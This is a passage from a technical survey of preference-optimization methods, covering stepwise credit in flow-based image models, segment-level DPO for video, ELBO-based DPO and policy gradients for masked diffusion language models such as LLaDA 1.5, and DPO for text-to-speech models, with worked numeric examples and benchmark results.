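With $\alpha=2$ and frequency scaled so that image and noise are equally strong at $k=1$ when $t=0.5$, the image outweighs the noise at frequencies below $(1-t)/t$. This limit rises from 0.11 at $t=0.9$ to 9 at $t=0.1$, so the finest visible patterns become 81 times finer. Early steps therefore settle the composition, and late steps add edges and textures.

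### Scoring an unfinished image

The main remedy is to estimate the clean image from the noisy one and score the estimate. A flow model's velocity gives such an estimate directly:

$$\hat x_0=x_t-t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

With $x_t=1.0$, $t=0.5$ and a velocity of 0.4, the estimate is 0.8. It approximates the average of all the clean images that could have led to this noisy state, so it tends to be blurry when there is a lot of noise. Savani and colleagues get a sharper estimate by following the deterministic sampler from $x_t$ to a clean image in five short steps. An ordinary reward model scores the result, and each denoising step gets credit for the change in score:

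$$g_t=r_{t-1}-r_t$$

Here $t$ is the number of remaining steps, and $r_t$ is the score of the estimate from $x_t$. The gains along a path add up to the final score minus the initial score. Rewarding the intermediate scores instead of the gains would encourage good intermediate estimates, whatever the final image looked like.

The table shows invented scores for two images with the same prompt and starting noise. Under ordinary GRPO, the final scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give image A an advantage of +1 and image B an advantage of −1 at every step. The stepwise method subtracts the mean of all eight gains (0.075) from each gain and divides by their standard deviation (0.15).

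| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: score of estimate | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| A: gain | | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| A: stepwise advantage | | +1.50 | −1.83 | +1.17 | −0.17 |
| A: ordinary advantage | | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B: score of estimate | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B: gain | | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| B: stepwise advantage | | −0.17 | +0.50 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
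| B: ordinary advantage | | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces A's second step, which made the image worse, and discourages B's second step, which improved it. Stepwise credit reverses both.

But suppose A's second step broke up a poor layout, and the third step could not have succeeded without it. With later changes included, the second step gained $-0.20+0.25+0.05=+0.10$, yet the stepwise method penalizes it heavily. Savani and colleagues also tried giving each step partial credit for later gains, but this did not significantly improve the results. They cite a proof that maximizing immediate gains is nearly optimal, but it assumes that the reward never falls and that gains diminish. They did not verify these conditions for their reward models, and their example paths contain clear drops in reward.

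### Does finer credit train better models?

Savani and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with several reward models. For the same number of training steps, stepwise credit reached higher rewards than Flow-GRPO in all four main settings, and its final reward was higher in three of them. After training on PickScore with guidance, the model scored 0.71 on GenEval, against 0.68 for Flow-GRPO and 0.63 for the original model. The largest improvements over Flow-GRPO were in counting and positioning objects, which fits the idea that early steps benefit most. Without guidance, both methods scored 0.60.

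Estimating and scoring the intermediate images adds 50 network predictions per generated image when there are 10 denoising steps, though many can run in parallel. With PickScore, generation took 24 seconds per iteration instead of 14, and with ImageReward it took 30 instead of 8. Savani and colleagues report that training still converged 20–40% sooner because it needed fewer iterations.

In a longer run with GenEval itself as the reward, the stepwise method reached 0.87 after 400 GPU hours. The comparison figure for Flow-GRPO, 0.72, comes from its original paper, not from a new run. Flow-GRPO eventually reached 0.95 in that paper, so the comparison suggests that the stepwise method learns faster, but not that it produces a better final model. Flow-GRPO also diverged in a text-rendering test where the stepwise method kept improving, but Liu and colleagues had trained Flow-GRPO successfully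 on text, so the settings may be partly responsible.

It is unclear how good the intermediate estimates have to be. Savani and colleagues write that using only one to three short steps makes the scores noisy and harms training, but two, five and eight steps gave similar results in their reported experiment.

*DenseGRPO* (2026) also rewards each step's gain. The deterministic sampler leads from any noisy state to exactly one finished image, so the method uses that image's score as the state's score. This avoids averaging over many possible endings, but the score can be misleading because the training path continues with random steps and may end at a different image. *DenseGRPO* also changes how the sampler explores by setting the noise level separately for each timestep. Flow-GRPO uses a single noise setting $a$ for the whole path, and scoring paths at every step suggests that this gives some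 timesteps an unsuitable range of alternatives.

Training at more timesteps can help even when all of them share the final image's advantage. *Pave-GRPO* (Ling, Bu et al., 2026) generates training images in 16 coarse steps. During the update, it also treats each sampled step it trains on as two or three smaller steps that end at the same state. On FLUX.1-dev, this method scored 14.62 on HPSv3, a reward model used in training, compared with 14.25 for Flow-GRPO. Each training step took 77 seconds instead of 71. Doubling the number of denoising steps reached only 14.37 and took 136 seconds per training step. However, the trained model's images became less varied, with nearly the same layout for a given prompt even when the starting noise differed.

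### Reading a score from the noise

Another option is to train a reward model that works on noisy images. Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, build one from the image generator itself. They freeze the generator and add 32 trainable tokens, called registers, which read its internal activations without changing them. A small network turns what the registers collect into a score. The reward model learns from pairs of images with the same amount of added noise to predict how HPSv3 or ImageReward ranks the clean versions.

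They tested the scores on 54,170 pairs of images for which people had marked a favourite. At $t=0.8$, where the mixture is 20% image and 80% noise, the registers' scores matched people's preferences 68.3% of the time on average across four benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%, and the best earlier model for noisy images reached 66.5%. HPSv3, the best model for clean images, reached 74.8% on those, about 6.5 points higher than the registers did on noisy ones.

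These figures come from finished images with noise added afterwards. The intermediate states a model produces while denoising can differ from these noised images, so accuracy may be lower during generation. The scores also preserve only rankings, so a higher score at the next timestep may not mean the image improved. They are therefore poorly suited to the subtraction in the stepwise method.

Feng and colleagues use the score's gradient instead. At each state that the current model visits, the gradient shows which small change would raise the predicted preference. The training target is the original model's next state plus a shift in that direction:

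$$x_{\text{target}}=x_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\,\|x_{\text{ref}}-x_t\|\,\hat g$$

Here $\hat g$ is the gradient scaled to length 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, the shift is one-fifth as long as the original step. The model learns to predict the target by minimizing squared error, so training needs neither random sampling nor groups of images. Near the end of denoising, at $t\le0.2$, $\alpha$ is zero and the model learns to match the original.

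On SD3-Medium, this raised the HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 11.57, while Flow-GRPO reached 10.26. The new method matched Flow-GRPO's scores with 14 to 33 times fewer GPU hours on the two models tested. Finer credit assignment can't explain all of this speedup, because the method also uses a gradient, which gives a direction for improvement that GRPO has to find by trial and error. The advantage also depended on the reward. With ImageReward as the target on FLUX.1-dev, Flow-GRPO scored 1.38 and the new method 1.37.

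The gradient can also steer an unchanged model during sampling. Steering only the first 18 of 42 steps kept about 80% of the improvement in HPSv3, which is more evidence that early steps matter most.

### Credit for parts of a video

Credit can also go to particular stretches of a video's running time, much as some speech systems attach preferences to individual tokens. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) labels preferences for one-second segments instead of whole clips.

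Wu and colleagues started from a bias in ordinary video preferences. If two videos come from independent noise, one may be clean but almost still, while the other has the requested motion but a distorted limb. People often choose the still one, and DPO then teaches the model to reduce motion. Wu and colleagues instead add different noise to two copies of a real video, at about 65–80% of the maximum level, and denoise both. Because this skips the early steps that set the motion, both results keep the real video's movement and differ mainly in details. The same second in both videos shows roughly the same event, so people can compare matching segments directly.

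The loss adds up the comparisons over the segments $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DenseDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\sum_f l_f\,(\delta_f^{1}-\delta_f^{2})\Big)$$

As in Diffusion-DPO, $\delta$ is the policy's denoising error minus the reference model's. The label $l_f$ is +1 if the first video is better in that segment, −1 if the second is better, and 0 for a tie. In more than 60% of the pairs, each video was better in at least one segment. A single label for such a pair would also reward the winner for the segments where it was worse.

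Wu and colleagues compared three models. Ordinary DPO used independent videos, a second version used aligned videos with whole-clip labels, and DenseDPO used aligned videos with segment labels. The first two had labels for 30,000 pairs and DenseDPO for 10,000, but the labeling took about the same human work. The table gives automatic scores on VideoJAM-bench, 128 prompts with difficult motion.

| Model | Amount of motion | Visual quality | Text alignment |
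|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.2 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.3 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Aligned videos, whole-clip labels | 84.7 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| DenseDPO | 85.4 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

Human raters also saw more motion with DenseDPO than with ordinary DPO and judged the two about equal otherwise. Wu and colleagues combined the segment labels into one majority vote per video to test whether the gain came just from people labeling short segments more carefully. Training on those votes gave a visual quality score of only 0.34, so the benefit came from keeping the labels separate.

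Short segments also help automatic judges. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with human preferences on 53% of five-second videos when it judged them whole and 71% when it judged each second separately and took a majority vote. But half-second segments required twice as much labelling and performed about the same as one-second segments, perhaps because half a second is too short to judge movement.

Training on aligned videos with whole-clip labels kept the motion but lost some quality. Wu and colleagues argue that DPO can make a model unlearn real data when the winner and loser are too similar. Large parts of both videos, such as the background, are nearly identical to the real video. DPO lowers the winner's denoising error in those parts and raises the loser's, and the two effects would cancel if the errors were equal. But an artifact in the loser also makes the network's predictions worse in the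 flawless parts of that video. Suppose its prediction for a background pixel is off by 0.10 in the winner and 0.12 in the loser. The gradient of a squared error is twice the error, so the winner's term pulls the prediction toward the correct value with a strength of 0.20, while the loser's term pushes it away with a strength of 0.24. If the network responds the same way to both, it gets worse at predicting the background, even though the background had no flaws.

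They tested the premise with FLUX.1-dev on 5,195 real images by blurring a central patch covering 6.25% of each image. The denoising error also rose outside the patch, and it rose more with stronger blur. This confirms the imbalance before training, but they did not train a model to show that it unlearns the unblurred parts. Segment labels reduce the problem by leaving out tied seconds. But in a second with a winner, the shared background still counts, and Wu and colleagues would ideally have a label for every pixel.

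## What changes for language models that do not write from left to right?

A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of mask tokens and fills them in over several steps. It produces ordinary text, but it cannot provide the exact log-probability used in DPO and policy gradients.

### Filling in the blanks

Training masks a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to predict them from the rest. During generation, the network predicts a token for every masked position at once. The sampler keeps some of these predictions, usually the most confident ones, masks the others again, and repeats the process until no masks remain. Most of the research uses LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

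The same answer can emerge through many different orders of unmasking, and its probability is a sum over all of them. At one token per step, a 100-token answer has about $10^{158}$ possible orders. Researchers therefore use an ELBO. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, a common version is

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\pi(y^i\mid y_{\text{masked}},x)\Big]\le\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

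where $l$ is a random number of tokens to mask, from 1 to $L$, and $y_{\text{masked}}$ is the answer with those tokens hidden. Computing the average exactly would take far too many masks, so training estimates it from a few random ones.

These estimates vary a lot from draw to draw. For a four-token answer, a draw that masks only one easy token, with log-probability −0.05, gives an estimate of $4\times(-0.05)=-0.2$. A draw that masks all four tokens, whose log-probabilities add up to −5, gives an estimate of −5.

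Some newer models partly return to left-to-right writing. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes LLaDA2.1, which writes its answer one block at a time, typically 32 tokens per block, and fills in each block in parallel. The log-probability of the answer is then a sum over blocks, and only the terms within each block need a surrogate.

### How noise gets into the DPO loss

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put ELBO estimates in place of the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss. The estimated margin for a preference pair is

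$$\hat s=\beta\big[\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_w)-\hat{\mathcal B}_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_l)-\hat{\mathcal B}_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

On average, $\hat s$ equals the true difference between the ELBOs. But the loss, $-\log\sigma(\hat s)$, is convex, so noise in $\hat s$ raises the average loss, as random timesteps do in Diffusion-DPO.

Suppose the true margin is 2, and the random masks give an estimate of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The loss should be 0.13, but it is either 0.69 or 0.02, with an average of 0.36. The variation between the two values is variance, and the difference between 0.36 and 0.13 is bias. The weight on the pair's gradient, $\sigma(-\hat s)$, should be 0.12 but averages 0.26, so training gives too much weight to a pair that the policy already ranks correctly.

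Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the margin limits both errors:

$$|\text{bias}|\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big],\qquad \text{added variance}\le4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big]$$

Making the margin less noisy therefore reduces both, but it does not change the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood, which they argue is negligible for a well-trained model.

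### Three ways to reduce the noise

Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), the method used to train LLaDA 1.5, first takes more samples to estimate the ELBO. It uses eight masked copies of each answer by default, and the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of copies.

It also spreads these samples over different timesteps, which here means different shares of masked tokens. With $n_t$ timesteps and $n_y$ masks at each, the variance is

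$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mathcal B})=\frac{V_t}{n_t}+\frac{V_y}{n_t\,n_y}$$

where $V_t$ is the variation between timesteps and $V_y$ the variation between masks at the same timestep. If both are 4, then four masks at one timestep give a variance of 5, while one mask at each of four timesteps gives 2. The cost is the same.

The last technique is to share the random draws. For each answer, the policy and the reference model see the same timesteps and the same masks. The winner and the loser do not share theirs: the variance formula in the paper assumes that their draws are independent. The variance of a difference between two estimates is

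$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\rho\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(A)\,\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation. If each estimate has variance 1, independent draws give $1+1=2$. With a correlation of 0.9, the result is $2-1.8=0.2$, ten times smaller. The correlation tends to be high because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. With shared masks, the margin is therefore exactly 0 at the first training step, while separate masks would make it pure noise.

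Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, although shared draws are more often called "common random numbers". Sharing makes the weight on each pair more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the noise in the direction of the update, because the reference model is frozen and its estimate contributes nothing to the gradient of the margin.

### What LLaDA 1.5 gained

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs, with $\beta=0.2$. This took about 405 H100 GPU hours, which they estimate was less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining. The table compares the trained model with the supervised model it started from. AlignBench and MT-Bench are scored out of 10, and the rest are percentages.

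| Benchmark | What it tests | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 78.6 | 83.3 |
| Math | Competition mathematics | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | Programming | 41.0 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 62.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Open-ended requests | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| AlignBench | Chat in Chinese | 5.4 | 5.9 |
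| MT-Bench | Chat over several turns | 7.2 | 7.3 |

Every score rose except the one on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, which fell from 37.0 to 35.7. Three of the gains are tiny.

The gains are hard to attribute to the preference loss alone. The data were private, and stronger language models had written some of the winning answers, so imitating those answers might have produced part of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues also chose the best answer length and block length separately for each model and benchmark. On HumanEval, for example, LLaDA wrote its answer as one block of 512 tokens, while LLaDA 1.5 wrote in blocks of 32. With a fixed length of 256 tokens, Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, list a higher score for LLaDA 1.5 than for LLaDA on school mathematics (80.5 against 77.2 on GSM8K), but not on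 harder mathematics (32.2 against 32.4 on MATH500).

The ablations vary one technique at a time.

| Timesteps × masks | Shared draws | Variance of margin | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
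| 4 × 1 | No | 2183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

More samples helped, and so did spreading them out. Sharing masks between the two models had by far the largest effect on the variance. Without sharing, the variance rose about a thousandfold, which implies that the two models' estimates have a correlation of roughly 0.999 when masks are shared. Yet without sharing, the GSM8K score dropped by less than a point, and Arena-Hard reached its best score. The measured variance of the gradient rose only from 2.5 to 10.6, which may explain why performance suffered little. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that separate masks expose the model to more varied data, but they did not test this.

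*LLaDA2.0* (2025) applies the basic recipe while scaling diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters. Its DPO stage uses 1.5 million preference pairs and an ELBO computed over blocks.

### Learning from single ratings

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, with no second answer to compare. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, train LLaDA on such ratings. They adapt Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method for autoregressive models that borrows from psychological research on gains and losses. Their loss for one answer is

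$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\sigma\big(\beta s\,[\hat r-b]\big)\Big),\qquad \hat r=\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y)-\hat{\mathcal B}_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $s$ is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, $\lambda$ weights the two classes, and $b$ is a baseline. The original KTO uses an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model as the baseline. That estimate requires too much computation here, so Jindal and colleagues use the average $\hat r$ in the batch instead.

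The baseline keeps the sigmoid's inputs in the range where its slope is steep. Suppose a batch has one good answer with $\hat r=42$ and one bad answer with $\hat r=38$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Without a baseline, the sigmoid's inputs are 4.2 and −3.8, where its slopes are only about 0.015 and 0.021. Subtracting the average of 40 makes both inputs 0.2, where the slope is about 0.25, close to its maximum. In three tests with different settings, the baseline raised the win rate against the original LLaDA by 5 to 9 percentage points.

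As judged by GPT-4o-mini, the trained model's answers beat LLaDA's 65.9% of the time on kto-mix-14k, a set of rated answers, and 62.3% of the time on UltraFeedback-Binary, where Jindal and colleagues had split existing pairs into single ratings. A second OpenAI judge gave similar figures, but there were no human judges. LLaDA 1.5 won 57.2% and 60.3% of the time on the same prompts. That comparison favours the new method because its training data came from the same collections as the test prompts. It does not show whether single ratings are as informative as pairs.

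Jindal and colleagues found that removing some of the good answers from the data lowered the win rate much more than removing some of the bad ones, even though they reweighted the classes to compensate.

### Policy gradients for masked models

Most policy-gradient research on these models uses mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check the answer, so it says more about optimization than about human taste. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) gives the general form, which keeps GRPO's group advantages and replaces the log-probability with a surrogate $S_\theta$:

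$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta S_\theta(x,y_i)\Big]$$

Methods that reuse samples also need the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, which they compute by exponentiating the difference between two noisy log-probability estimates. If the true difference is 0 but the estimated difference is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the ratio is 2.72 or 0.37. Its average is 1.54 instead of 1, and both values fall outside the usual clipping range.

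The survey by Ma and colleagues covers more than twenty methods from 2025 and 2026. The table shows a selection with different surrogates.

| Method | Date | Surrogate for the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | April 2025 | Token log-probabilities from one pass with the whole answer and part of the prompt masked |
| DiffuCoder | June 2025 | Token log-probabilities averaged over two complementary masks |
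| wd1 | July 2025 | Token log-probabilities from the current model only, with no ratio |
| d2 | September 2025 | Probability of the denoising path, with neighbouring steps merged |
| GDPO | October 2025 | ELBO, with partly deterministic sampling to reduce noise |
| SPG | October 2025 | ELBO for good answers and an upper bound for bad ones |
| ESPO | December 2025 | ELBO of the whole answer, treated as a single action |
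| GDSD | May 2026 | None; the model learns from its own predictions, adjusted by the advantage |
| Mask-aware policy gradients | July 2026 | Probability of the denoising path, including the order of unmasking |

d1 is cheap, but it predicts each token without seeing the rest of the answer, which is quite unlike most of the generation process. SPG addresses a weakness of the ELBO. Raising a lower bound forces the true log-likelihood to stay above a higher floor, but lowering it forces nothing. An answer with a log-likelihood of −10 and an ELBO of −12 can keep its log-likelihood while the ELBO drops to −15. Pushing down an upper bound does make a bad answer less likely once the bound falls below the current log-likelihood.

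Path-based methods, like DDPO, use the probabilities of the denoising steps, so they need no bound. Raajesh and colleagues point out that each step involves two choices, which tokens to predict and which positions to reveal, and that earlier methods trained only the first. The usual sampler always reveals the most confident positions, so training has no probability to adjust for that choice, much as with a step of a deterministic flow sampler. Raajesh and colleagues make the choice of positions random. If three masked positions have predicted tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a sampler at temperature 1 uses those same probabilities to choose which position to reveal first. Training can then reinforce an order that led to a correct answer.

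With 256-token answers, this method scored 85.9% on GSM8K and 43.1% on HumanEval, while a path-based version that ignored the order scored 83.3% and 39.9%. The gain may partly come from the random sampler. To save computation, the method merges steps and evaluates only some of them, so the gradient is approximate in practice.

The strongest evidence that sampling noise matters comes from changing only the estimator. *See Every Block Once* (He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2026) uses GRPO with an ELBO-like surrogate computed over four blocks. Four random draws miss at least one block 91% of the time. The paper instead evaluates each block exactly once, which removes the variance due to the choice of blocks. For example, if the variance between blocks is 3 and the variance within a block is 1, the variance of the estimate is $(3+1)/4=1$ with four random draws and $1/4$ with one draw per block.

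The average score over five benchmarks rose from 50.1 to 62.9 with the same number of samples. Most of the gain came from Sudoku, which rose from 61.2 to 91.4, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, which rose from 44.1 to 66.4. HumanEval rose by less than two points. In the same comparison, the untrained LLaDA averaged 36.2, d1 40.1, wd1 50.1 and SPG 57.9.

Smaller differences between these methods deserve little trust. SPG's published GSM8K score is 86.1%, but Raajesh and colleagues got 83.9% when they ran its public code, while He and colleagues report 80.3% with their own training settings.

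## How are speech generators trained not to skip, invent or mispronounce words?

Many text-to-speech systems are autoregressive language models that generate codec tokens instead of words. The model receives a text and a few seconds of a person's voice, and generates speech of the text in that voice one token at a time. It computes an exact probability for every token, so DPO works without a likelihood surrogate. The harder problems are judging a recording automatically and finding which of its several hundred tokens caused an error.

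### How a speech model loses its place

A 25-word sentence takes about ten seconds to say, which is 400 tokens for a codec that produces 40 tokens a second. The model has to produce about 16 tokens for each word, in order, and stop after the last word. Its architecture doesn't enforce this order, because its attention mechanism can draw on any part of the text at every step. Training examples teach the model to move steadily through the text, but it can still lose its place. It skips words if its attention jumps ahead and repeats them if its attention gets stuck or goes back. If its attention is spread thinly over the text, it may say words that are not there.

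Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026), in *AlignDPO*, examined this problem in a speech model with 530 million parameters. Only three of the model's 336 attention heads, which each weigh the text in their own way, moved through it in a nearly straight line. An automatic detector flagged skipped, repeated or invented words in 29.8% of the model's recordings of 706 test sentences. The true share is lower, because people who checked a sample of the detector's alarms confirmed only about half of them.

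### Turning transcripts into preference pairs

Developers usually use a speech recognizer, rather than human listeners, to find such errors. The model reads the same sentence several times, the recognizer transcribes each reading, and a program compares the transcripts with the text. The table shows four hypothetical readings of the ten-word sentence "The last train to Leeds leaves tonight at nine fifteen". Speaker similarity measures how close the voice is to the sample voice.

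| Reading | What the recognizer hears | WER | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The full sentence | 0% | 0.78 |
| B | "... tonight at fifteen" | 10% | 0.74 |
| C | "... to to Leeds ..." | 10% | 0.80 |
| D | The full sentence | 0% | 0.70 |

A and D have no errors, B has one deletion and C has one insertion. A is the best winner because its voice is closer to the target speaker's than D's is. B is a better loser than C because C's voice is the closest of the four, and using C as the loser would also teach the model to move away from that voice. Developers often add an automatic estimate of naturalness to the ranking.

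With reading A as the winner and reading B as the loser, DPO raises the log-probability of A's tokens and lowers that of B's. At 40 tokens a second, each reading has about 150 tokens. B's only mistake is the jump from "at" to "fifteen", and the skipped word has no tokens to penalize. Because the loss covers all of B's tokens, it also penalizes the rhythm and pitch of the correctly read words. These side effects average out over many pairs only if rhythm and pitch are unrelated to the errors.

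*JoyVoice* (2025), from JD.com, used a simple rule that pairs every reading with a character error rate (CER) of zero, as the winner, with every reading that contains errors, as the loser. Three clean readings and two flawed ones thus give six pairs. CER is WER calculated on characters instead of words, which suits languages such as Chinese. DPO on these pairs lowered the CER of a two-stage version of the system from 1.13% to 0.73% in Chinese and its WER from 1.75% to 1.45% in English. On a set of hard Chinese sentences, CER fell from 6.07% to 5.56%.

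Zhou and colleagues filtered much more strictly. Their original model produced 20 to 30 readings of each text, including tongue twisters and phone numbers. A program separated the readings into clean and flawed groups, counting any reading with a skipped word as flawed. It then ranked the readings in each group by word error rate, speaker similarity and how well the audio lined up with the text. The researchers kept a pair only if the preferred reading also sounded more like the target speaker and two different speech recognizers agreed on both readings, which guards against pairs based on a recognizer's own mistakes. This produced 156,000 pairs without human labels.

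### Voxtral TTS, language by language

In *Voxtral TTS*, Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to a Mistral system that generates speech in nine languages. Its codec divides each second of audio into 12.5 frames, each with one semantic token, which mainly carries the words, and 36 acoustic tokens, which carry the sound of the voice. A language model generates the semantic tokens one after another, and a small flow-matching model produces the acoustic ones.

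This design needs two losses. The semantic tokens have exact probabilities, so they use the standard DPO loss. For the acoustic tokens, the velocity error stands in for the likelihood, as in the flow version of Diffusion-DPO. Each frame gets its own random timestep, and the policy and the reference model see the same noise. The loss sums the errors over all frames, because dividing by the winner's length made training unstable.

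The developers ranked readings by word error rate (WER), speaker similarity, steadiness of volume, language models' judgments, and scores from UTMOS-v2, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. The table shows the results of direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Test | WER before | WER after | UTMOS before | UTMOS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.80% | 2.68% | 3.01 | 3.07 |
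| Dutch | 3.10% | 1.99% | 3.85 | 3.89 |
| English | 0.84% | 0.63% | 4.25 | 4.30 |
| French | 5.01% | 3.22% | 2.76 | 2.83 |
| German | 4.08% | 0.83% | 3.05 | 3.12 |
| Hindi | 3.39% | 4.99% | 3.43 | 3.56 |
| Italian | 2.18% | 1.32% | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Portuguese | 1.17% | 1.02% | 3.60 | 3.66 |
| Spanish | 0.56% | 0.51% | 3.38 | 3.41 |

The average WER over the nine languages fell from 2.57% to 1.91%, with German accounting for more than half of the net improvement. The change was small in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Liu, Tacnet and colleagues also noticed fewer skipped and invented words, and fewer recordings that faded out toward the end. Speaker similarity hardly changed.

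It is unclear why Hindi got worse. Its predicted quality, as measured by UTMOS, rose more than that of any other language, so a developer who looked only at UTMOS would have counted Hindi as the greatest success. The developers call UTMOS a loose proxy that is poorly calibrated across languages. In blind tests, listeners preferred the finished system to a commercial rival, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, in 68.4% of voice-cloning comparisons, but these tests did not compare the model before and after DPO.

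Training also had to be brief, because longer training on its own recordings made the model sound more robotic. The developers made one pass over the pairs with a very low learning rate and kept training on real high-quality speech at the same time.

### Rewarding a steady path through the text

Pairs based on WER tell the model which reading was better, but not that it should follow the text from left to right. AlignDPO adds this with a second term in the loss. Let $a_{t,j}$ be the share of attention that an attention head gives to text unit $j$ while the model produces speech token $t$. The term, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all paths that go through the $L$ text units in order:

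$$L_{\text{CTC}}=-\frac{1}{L}\log\sum_{\text{ordered paths }\pi}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}a_{t,\pi_t}$$

With two text units and three speech tokens, only two ordered paths cover both units, 1-1-2 and 1-2-2. This example leaves out an extra "blank" option that the real formula includes. If a head gives unit 1 attention of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 across the three tokens, and unit 2 the rest, each path has a probability of 0.405. The probabilities add up to 0.81, and the loss is 0.11. If the head gets stuck and gives unit 1 attention of 0.9 at every token, they add up to only 0.09, and the loss is 1.20.

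The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{CTC}}(\text{winner})$$

with $\lambda=0.1$. The CTC term applies only to the three heads that already followed the text, and only when the model processes the winner. A loser may skip or repeat words, so there may be no correct path for the heads to learn.

In the table, a severe error means at least four wrong content words in one recording.

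| Model | WER | Flagged recordings | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 7.0% | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| DPO with CTC term | 5.2% | 11.3% | 0.6% |

Ordinary DPO achieved most of the improvement, but the additional gain from the CTC term is statistically significant. Human checks of 53 recordings per model showed the same ranking. The number of recordings with real errors fell from 24 to 10 with ordinary DPO, and to 5 with the CTC term. In a listening test that excluded recordings with word errors, 15 listeners preferred the sound of AlignDPO in 46% of cases and ordinary DPO in 34%, and had no preference in the rest.

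Increasing the pressure on the attention heads helped only up to a point. When Zhou and colleagues applied the CTC term at full weight during ordinary supervised training, the heads focused very sharply, but they could still focus on the wrong word, and the detector still flagged 28.6% of recordings.

Applying the term to losers as well made no significant difference on the normal test sentences. On 500 long and difficult sentences, it raised WER from 27.0% to 30.2%, about the same as for ordinary DPO. Even AlignDPO made severe errors in 29.6% of these difficult recordings. The model is also small and started with a high error rate, so a stronger one may have less to gain.

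### Correcting a single ambiguous word

Sometimes a model says a word clearly but with the wrong pronunciation. The Japanese word 辛い means "spicy" when read *karai* and "hard" or "painful" when read *tsurai*, and the right reading can only be determined from context. In *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, Kotoge and Sasaki (2025) trained a model on 5,000 sentences containing this word.

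Preference pairs worked poorly here. The model read each sentence five times, and only 10.5% of the sentences produced both a right and a wrong reading, which a pair requires. The model read the rest either right every time or wrong every time. Pairs therefore leave out the sentences that the model always misreads. GRPO also gets no reward signal from these sentences, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group is equally wrong.

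Kotoge and Sasaki instead start from KTO, which learns from single good or bad outputs, and apply it to each token. Their method, token-level Kahneman-Tversky optimization (TKTO), first trains two helper models. One learns from the correct labels and the other from the same data with good and bad swapped. Where the two disagree about a token, that token probably matters. Its weight is

$$w_t=\exp\Big(\mu\,\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t)}{\pi^-(y_t)}\Big)$$

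where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities from the two helpers, and $\mu$ is positive for good recordings and negative for bad ones. The method also limits the log-ratio to a fixed range. For the ambiguous word in bad recordings, the average log-ratio was −1.54. With $\mu=-1$, this would give a weight of 4.7, while a token on which the helpers agree has a weight of 1. The weights therefore find the mispronounced word without anyone marking its position.

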